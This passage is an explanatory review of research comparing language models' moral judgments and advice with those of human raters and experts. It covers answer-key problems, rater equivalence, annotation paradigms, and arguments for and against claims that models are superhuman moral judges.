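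Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Chance errors in the human averages account for only about 0.1 of this, because the researchers compared every model with the same averages. The remaining correlation matters to anyone who wants to replace a panel of people with a panel of models, since voting can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

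Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a less favourable result from a team led by Matthew Grizzard. The team compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

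A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be inaccurate. If a model rated every situation two points too high, the correlation would be perfect even though every rating was wrong. Strimling and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in GPT-5, whose estimates correlated slightly better with the human averages than GPT-4.5's did but were further from them. Grizzard's result doesn't contradict theirs, since a model can be closer to the average than almost any individual is and still be noticeably wrong about it.

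### Moral explanations and advice that readers prefer

Other researchers have asked readers to rate moral explanations or advice from people and models. These studies have no answer key. The ratings measure perceived quality, which depends on how well a text is written as well as on whether its advice is good.

An early example is *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with two answers, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT. People found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

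*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with undergraduates. The researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters helped choose the best student answer for each act, while the researchers kept the first answer GPT-4 produced.

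A sample of 286 American adults then compared the ten pairs without knowing that a computer had written half of the answers. They agreed more with GPT-4's answers and found them more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and more like the work of a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

Readers consistently but modestly preferred GPT-4. The scale ran from −10 (choosing GPT-4 every time) to +10 (choosing the student every time), and the median overall score was −1.4. A reader who always had a preference would get that score by choosing GPT-4 about 57% of the time. The p-value was below 0.001, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance in which readers took part. However, the test treats only the readers as a sample, not the answers, and ten pairs of answers provide limited evidence about students and GPT-4 in general.

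In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both wrote that the act was wrong, so readers could only choose between their explanations. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, and GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the human answers. Once readers were told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, the typical reader identified it correctly about seven times in ten, and 70% of readers said that the answers differed in word choice and in length.

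A published critique, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had themselves written that style and content are hard to separate, and had recommended repeating the test with answers of more similar length.

### One newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger human comparison, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas.

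Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not significantly different in nuance. In a first study with 501 raters, moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5-turbo also scored slightly higher than those from a representative sample of Americans.

The Ethicist comparison has the same weakness as the 5.1% human error on ImageNet, because one man represents all experts. Ratings from 900 people can measure quite precisely which answers Americans prefer, but not how well another ethicist would have done. Andrej Karpathy's ImageNet answers could at least be checked against an answer key. Appiah also wrote for newspaper readers, who may want to be entertained or challenged, and he wasn't trying to get high ratings in a survey. Good moral advice can be unwelcome, and would be rated lower for it.

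The published title refers only to "perceived" expertise. Scientific American quotes an earlier version as making the stronger claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The magazine also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who advised readers to treat such studies with caution because the questions put to *The Ethicist* are so difficult.

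*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, by a Wharton School team that includes Christian Terwiesch, used 20 questions from the same column. The team showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers so that it would write more like him, which was meant to reduce the effect of style. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that the team assembled three groups of raters, one of them a panel of ethics experts that included four pastors. Expert judges are an improvement if the question is whether advice is good and not just popular, but Appiah was still the only human adviser in the comparison.

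Not every study finds a preference for models. In *A moral Turing test*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, participants read justifications that people and models had given for moral and non-moral choices. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Overall, they were no more likely to agree with one source than the other.

### The same verdict for different reasons

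A model can also agree with people about what is wrong but disagree about why. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, also compared models' reasons with people's.

The researchers selected 500 items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Three annotators from a pool of five, all with a broadly Central European background, labelled each item and gave reasons. The researchers used the majority vote as the answer key, though they stress that it is only a point of comparison, not moral truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority vote on 88% to 89% of the items.

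Two annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which measure agreement with the majority of annotators. Given the published figures, the best model could have agreed with individual annotators anywhere from 83% to 90% of the time, so we can't tell whether it did as well as another person.

For some items, people and models also chose reasons from a list. When they could choose several, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When they could choose only one, the researchers measured the share of identical choices.

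| Reasons for judgments about | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs (several reasons) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses (several reasons) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Duties and excuses (one main reason) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice (one reason) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People often gave different reasons from the models, but they also differed from one another. In the first two rows, a person shared almost as many reasons with a model as with another person. The last column pools the three leading models with four smaller open ones, so it may understate how many reasons people share with the best models.

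The models differed more clearly from the annotators in the reasons they chose. In one item, someone asks whether you aren't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the reply is "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). The models seem to have reacted to the theft rather than to the question about the toll. Machidon and colleagues caution, though, that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

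Another item shows how much the answer key depends on a few people. A man claims that he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable. The leading models disagreed, as many people would, and were marked wrong.

### Experts who share a definition

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) looked at how expertise changes the comparison. They collected German texts and labelled those that use moral values to support a demand, such as a call to stop eating meat because animals suffer. They gave 150 passages to five project members and compared each member with five models, each tested with seven prompts. The three "experts" had worked on the project for more than one or two years, and the two student assistants for a few months.

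The experts agreed with each other more than any other group did. They labelled an average of 38% of the passages as moralizing, compared with 23% to 24% for the students and 59% for the models. The students' labels were nevertheless closer to the models' than the experts' were. A study with only the students as human raters would therefore have made the models look more human than one that used the experts.

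The experts' agreement doesn't prove they were right. "Expert" here means someone who knows the project's definition well, and people who have spent a year or more applying the same definition will naturally agree. In the corpus's own labels, which came from several rounds of review, 73 of the 150 passages (49%) are labeled as moralizing, well above the experts' average.

Becker and colleagues also examined the passages that models had labelled as moralizing when most of the five people had not. Some were borderline, and others lacked the context needed to decide. In many cases, though, a word such as "duty" or "responsibility" had triggered the label even though it appeared in a neutral description or a quotation. The same tendency could help explain why the models in Skorski and Landowska's study missed so few moral values and raised more false alarms than people, although that study used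 different models and a different task.

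## Which lessons carry over to moral judgment

Someone who writes that a model "exceeds human moral raters" may be making any of three claims. Each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model predicts a population's average answer better than one member does. | many people from that population, who make the same prediction as the model, scored against a key that leaves out their own answers |
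| The model predicts the average better than a panel does. | the same, with people's answers combined into panels of increasing size |
| The model judges moral questions better than people do. | a standard of good judgment that doesn't depend on the raters |

Strimling and colleagues come close to supporting the claim about individuals, but they did not ask people to predict the average. Neither they nor Skorski and Landowska compared a model with panels.

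Predicting people's judgments accurately is not the same as judging well. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with arithmetic. Some people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat that mistake, so some of its answers would be wrong even though its predictions were right. In arithmetic, anyone can show the error by dividing ten by a half, which gives twenty.

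Even if every moral question has a right answer, agreement with raters' labels can't show whether a model answers more of them correctly than people do. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. Suppose raters label 90 of 100 items correctly. A model that gets all 100 right matches 90 of their labels. So does a model that repeats the raters' ten mistakes and adds ten of its own, though it gets only 80 items right.

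### Five raters and one act

Suppose five people rate an act from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely acceptable) and answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Their average is 4.4. A model predicts this average exactly.

| Rater's answer | Rater's distance from 4.4 | Average of the other four | Rater's distance from that average | Model's distance from that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
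| 3 | 1.4 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 0.65 |

The model is closer to the average than any of the five people, and this remains true when each person's own answer is left out of the average. A researcher could truthfully report that the model outperformed 100% of the raters.

But the average doesn't show that two people think the act is wrong, two think it is acceptable, and one is in the middle. Five people who almost agree, answering 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, would also average 4.4. Someone who sees only the model's answer can't tell these two groups apart.

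The comparison also doesn't show who is right. If the act is seriously wrong and 2 is the best answer, the rater who chose 2 made no mistake, and the model is off by 2.4 points. If 7 is the best answer, the model is off by 2.6. The model wins the comparison in both cases because the answer key is the average of the raters' opinions.

Even as a forecast, a perfect match with five people is weak evidence. The 95% interval for their population's average runs from 1.8 to 7.0, nearly the whole scale.

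### How many raters is a model worth?

When opinions vary widely, most people's own views are far from the average, so beating individuals is easy. A fairer test is to find out how many people's answers we would have to average to predict as well as the model does. Resnick and colleagues call this number the model's rater equivalence. With five raters, the test could work like this:

1. Hold out one rater, whose answer is the target.
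2. Predict the target from one other rater's answer, then from the average of two, three and four others. Square the errors and average them over every possible choice of raters.
3. Score the model against the same held-out raters.
4. Find the panel size that gives the same error as the model.

A panel of k other raters has an average squared error of s²(1 + 1/k), where s² is the variance of the raters' answers (4.3 in the example).

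| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One other rater | 8.60 |
| Average of two | 6.45 |
| Average of three | 5.73 |
| Average of four | 5.38 |
| The model's 4.4 | 3.44 |

The model beats even the panel of four, but skill alone doesn't explain its result. Someone who knew the population's exact average would still expect an error of about 4.3, because individuals differ from the average. The model did better only because the example set its answer to the exact average of these five people.

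A real test therefore needs many acts, so that luck evens out. If a model's average error were 6.0 on acts that divided people this much, it would be more accurate than a typical individual or a panel of two raters, but less accurate than a panel of three. By a similar estimate, GPT-4.5's forecasts of social norms are as accurate as those of a panel of about six untrained people.

Combining people's answers poorly weakens the panel and makes the model look better. Resnick and colleagues therefore propose a method that uses all the items to estimate how likely the next rater is to give each answer, instead of counting votes. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a related measure, an "effective human sample size", for models that simulate survey answers.

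A model's score also depends on whether it is compared with individual raters or with their majority vote. If 60% of people think an act is wrong, a model that answers "wrong" matches 60% of individual raters, but it almost always matches the majority vote of a very large panel. Resnick and colleagues show that when disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, researchers should score a model against one rater at a time and average the scores. Scoring against the majority vote leaves the 40% who disagree out of the result.

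### What carries over from ImageNet and SuperGLUE

The lessons that apply directly to moral judgment include comparing models with panels and reporting who the raters were. Reporting the raters matters even more here because, while a different choice of test-takers on ImageNet changes the human score, a different choice of raters in a moral survey also changes the answer key.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that non-Black raters are more likely than others to call African American English toxic, and that young adults are more likely than older people to call random social media comments toxic. A model could therefore rank above most raters in one group and below most in another with the same answers. Röttger and colleagues write that representing a population's views on a single item takes dozens or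 even hundreds of raters. One study they cite asked 641 people about only 15 texts.

Testing several people matters for the same reason as on ImageNet, where one man's results were taken to represent all trained humans. How researchers choose among the answers also matters. Kilov and colleagues had 22 people answer questions about 12 published moral scenarios, collecting four to six human answers per scenario. They picked the best human answer for each scenario but used the first answer from each of six models. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

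GPT-4o's answers did significantly better than the human answers on four of the five questions, including which answer best identified the morally relevant facts. On that question, its lead corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons (calculated from the published estimate). No model did significantly worse than people on any question. The human answers were the best of a handful, so beating them is a better result than beating an average member of the public. But Kilov and colleagues call the general public "a relatively low bar", and the judges were also members of the public.

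The test conditions were less convincing. The models might have seen the published scenarios in training, and the scenarios' writers had already picked out the facts that mattered. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that included irrelevant details, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. This time several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant facts.

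The reversal resembles the models' larger losses on ImageNetV2, though here the task became harder in a specific way. The second test is closer to real use because people who seek advice rarely know which facts matter. But it used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

Instructions can differ too. Skorski and Landowska didn't give the models the warning against speculation that the Twitter annotators had received.

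### Where no expert can correct the key

ImageNet's auditors could correct a snake's label by tracing the photograph to a biologist, and the 2020 raters could ask a dog-show judge about a difficult breed. People who disagree about a breed usually agree on what would settle the question, such as a pedigree. But two people may accept all the same facts about animals and still disagree about eating meat.

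Snoswell and colleagues argue that where reasonable people can disagree, there is often no single correct moral answer. Yet 52 of the 69 studies they surveyed compare models with a reference standard, and only ten test whether a verdict is within the range of reasonable views.

Some moral labels are mistakes that a researcher can correct, and people agree strongly on some questions. Röttger and colleagues mention a survey in eight countries where people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful, but views on sexually explicit language varied widely. Researchers could therefore write an answer key for clear cases, but a model that gets only those right isn't superhuman, because people get them right too.

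Someone who believes in moral truth could object that disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer. People once disagreed about slavery, and its defenders were wrong. This is a good reply to the view that all moral opinions are equally correct, but it also weakens the case for using average opinion as the answer key. In a society where most people accepted slavery, that key would have marked opponents of slavery wrong and rewarded a model for siding with the majority. Even if there is a right answer, researchers still need an accepted way to find it.

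### Asking for opinions or enforcing a rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask raters for their own views and treat their disagreements as information. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write one view into guidelines and ask raters to apply it, so disagreement means a rater has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear.

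They tested the difference with 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
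| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't increase agreement, but the detailed guidelines did. This is good evidence that guidelines can make people label consistently, but not that these raters became better at recognising what is truly hateful, because another set of guidelines might have produced equally strong agreement on different labels.

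More training doesn't always improve a moral study. The 400-page guide for ImageNet's raters taught them where one category ends and the next begins. A similar guide to moral questions could replace the raters' views with its author's. A high human score would then show that people had learned the guide, but would show little about their moral judgment.

A prescriptive key can still support a useful superhuman claim. Suppose a company wants moderators to remove posts that break its rules. The moderators can misapply a rule, and the company can correct their labels. If a model is more accurate than the moderators, the company learns that the model applies its policy better, but not whether the policy is fair.

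With a descriptive key, an attentive rater who honestly reports an opinion can't be wrong about it, so a model can outperform the rater only at predicting such opinions. Problems arise when developers collect opinions and then present the results as moral guidance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this criticism of Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgments. Critics objected that the data came from a narrow group of people, and that the model was meant to become a source of moral judgment, not just a summary of their opinions.

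### The case for the superhuman reading

The best argument that models are better moral judges than people starts from how well they predict the average ratings of large panels. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings of the scenarios. Suppose each person's judgment is partly insight and partly random error. Averaging many judgments would cancel much of the error, so the average would be closer to the truth than most individuals are. A model that predicts the average better than almost all of 555 people would also be closer to the truth than almost all of them.

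This argument is most convincing for manners, because whether something is rude depends largely on whether people find it rude. Whether eating meat is wrong doesn't depend on people's opinions in the same way.

Another advantage of models is breadth. Each person in the norms study rated only a small share of the scenarios, while the models rated them all. Models can also label tweets, forum comments and news passages without special preparation. No human rater could cover that much material in a reasonable time, and anyone who tried would get tired.

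Defenders can also point to consistency, though giving similar answers to the same question is a weak form of it. Kilov and colleagues collected five answers per scenario from each model and found them so similar that they used only the first. A stronger form is transitivity, which requires that someone who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience also rank honesty above obedience.

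*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on sets of moral choices. When the researchers pooled the choices, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok all met one standard of transitivity. In the individual sets, their choices met it less than half the time, and the pooled rankings matched none of the patterns in those sets, which means averaging produced the orderly ranking. People may be inconsistent too, so the result refutes a claim of superhuman consistency only if people do at least as well on the same sets.

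Kilov and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and co-authors, in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content. Those models are now old, but the study shows that a model can score well on an ethics test and still have poor judgment.

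### The case against it

Averaging cancels random errors but leaves shared biases in place. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of moral violations with average human ratings. The models were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and milder about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, with the largest gap on loyalty. Without an independent standard, we can't say whether people or models have the better priorities.

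The case against calling models superhuman is even stronger on questions that divide people. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour, with an average of 32 human verdicts on each. They asked models for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the share of human and model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable.

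When people agreed, the models answered "acceptable" about as often as people did. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' rate differed from the human rate by an average of about 34 percentage points, as if people were evenly split and a model answered "acceptable" 84% of the time. A mixed panel of models narrowed the gap only slightly, to about 30 points.

Russo and colleagues' comparison has a weakness that mirrors the one in the norms study. They repeatedly asked a model for its own verdict rather than asking it to predict how people would divide. A person asked the same question 32 times would probably also repeat one answer. A model might correctly predict that a dilemma would divide people even if its own verdicts didn't reflect this. When the researchers gave models sets of values that people often mention on a topic, the match improved by 64%, so part of the gap depends on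 how they asked.

Confident verdicts on divisive questions are still a problem for anyone who relies on a model for advice. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that the Claude 4.5 and GPT models often agree with people but are overconfident when they don't. On its measure of indecision, people scored 0.6 and these models 0.2 or less. Two other models scored about as high as people, so overconfidence isn't inevitable.

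Most studies also leave the models' reasons unscored. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one test models' verdicts, while 33 ask for justifications. Only three test whether a model can recognise that it needs more information before it judges. A model can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, and that reason may lead it to a wrong verdict in the next case. Machidon and colleagues found that models and people often reach the same verdict for different reasons.

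In a *Nature* paper, the philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities similarly argue that current tests can't prove moral competence, according to an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. They want evidence of how and why a model responds as it does before anyone relies on it for decisions such as who should receive an organ transplant.

Some researchers, including Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) in *MoReBench*, have begun to score reasoning directly. Someone still has to decide what counts as a good reason, so opinion can enter this kind of answer key as well. But people who disagree about a verdict can sometimes agree that an argument is poor. Two doctors may disagree about whether to continue a patient's treatment but both reject advice that never mentions what the patient wanted.
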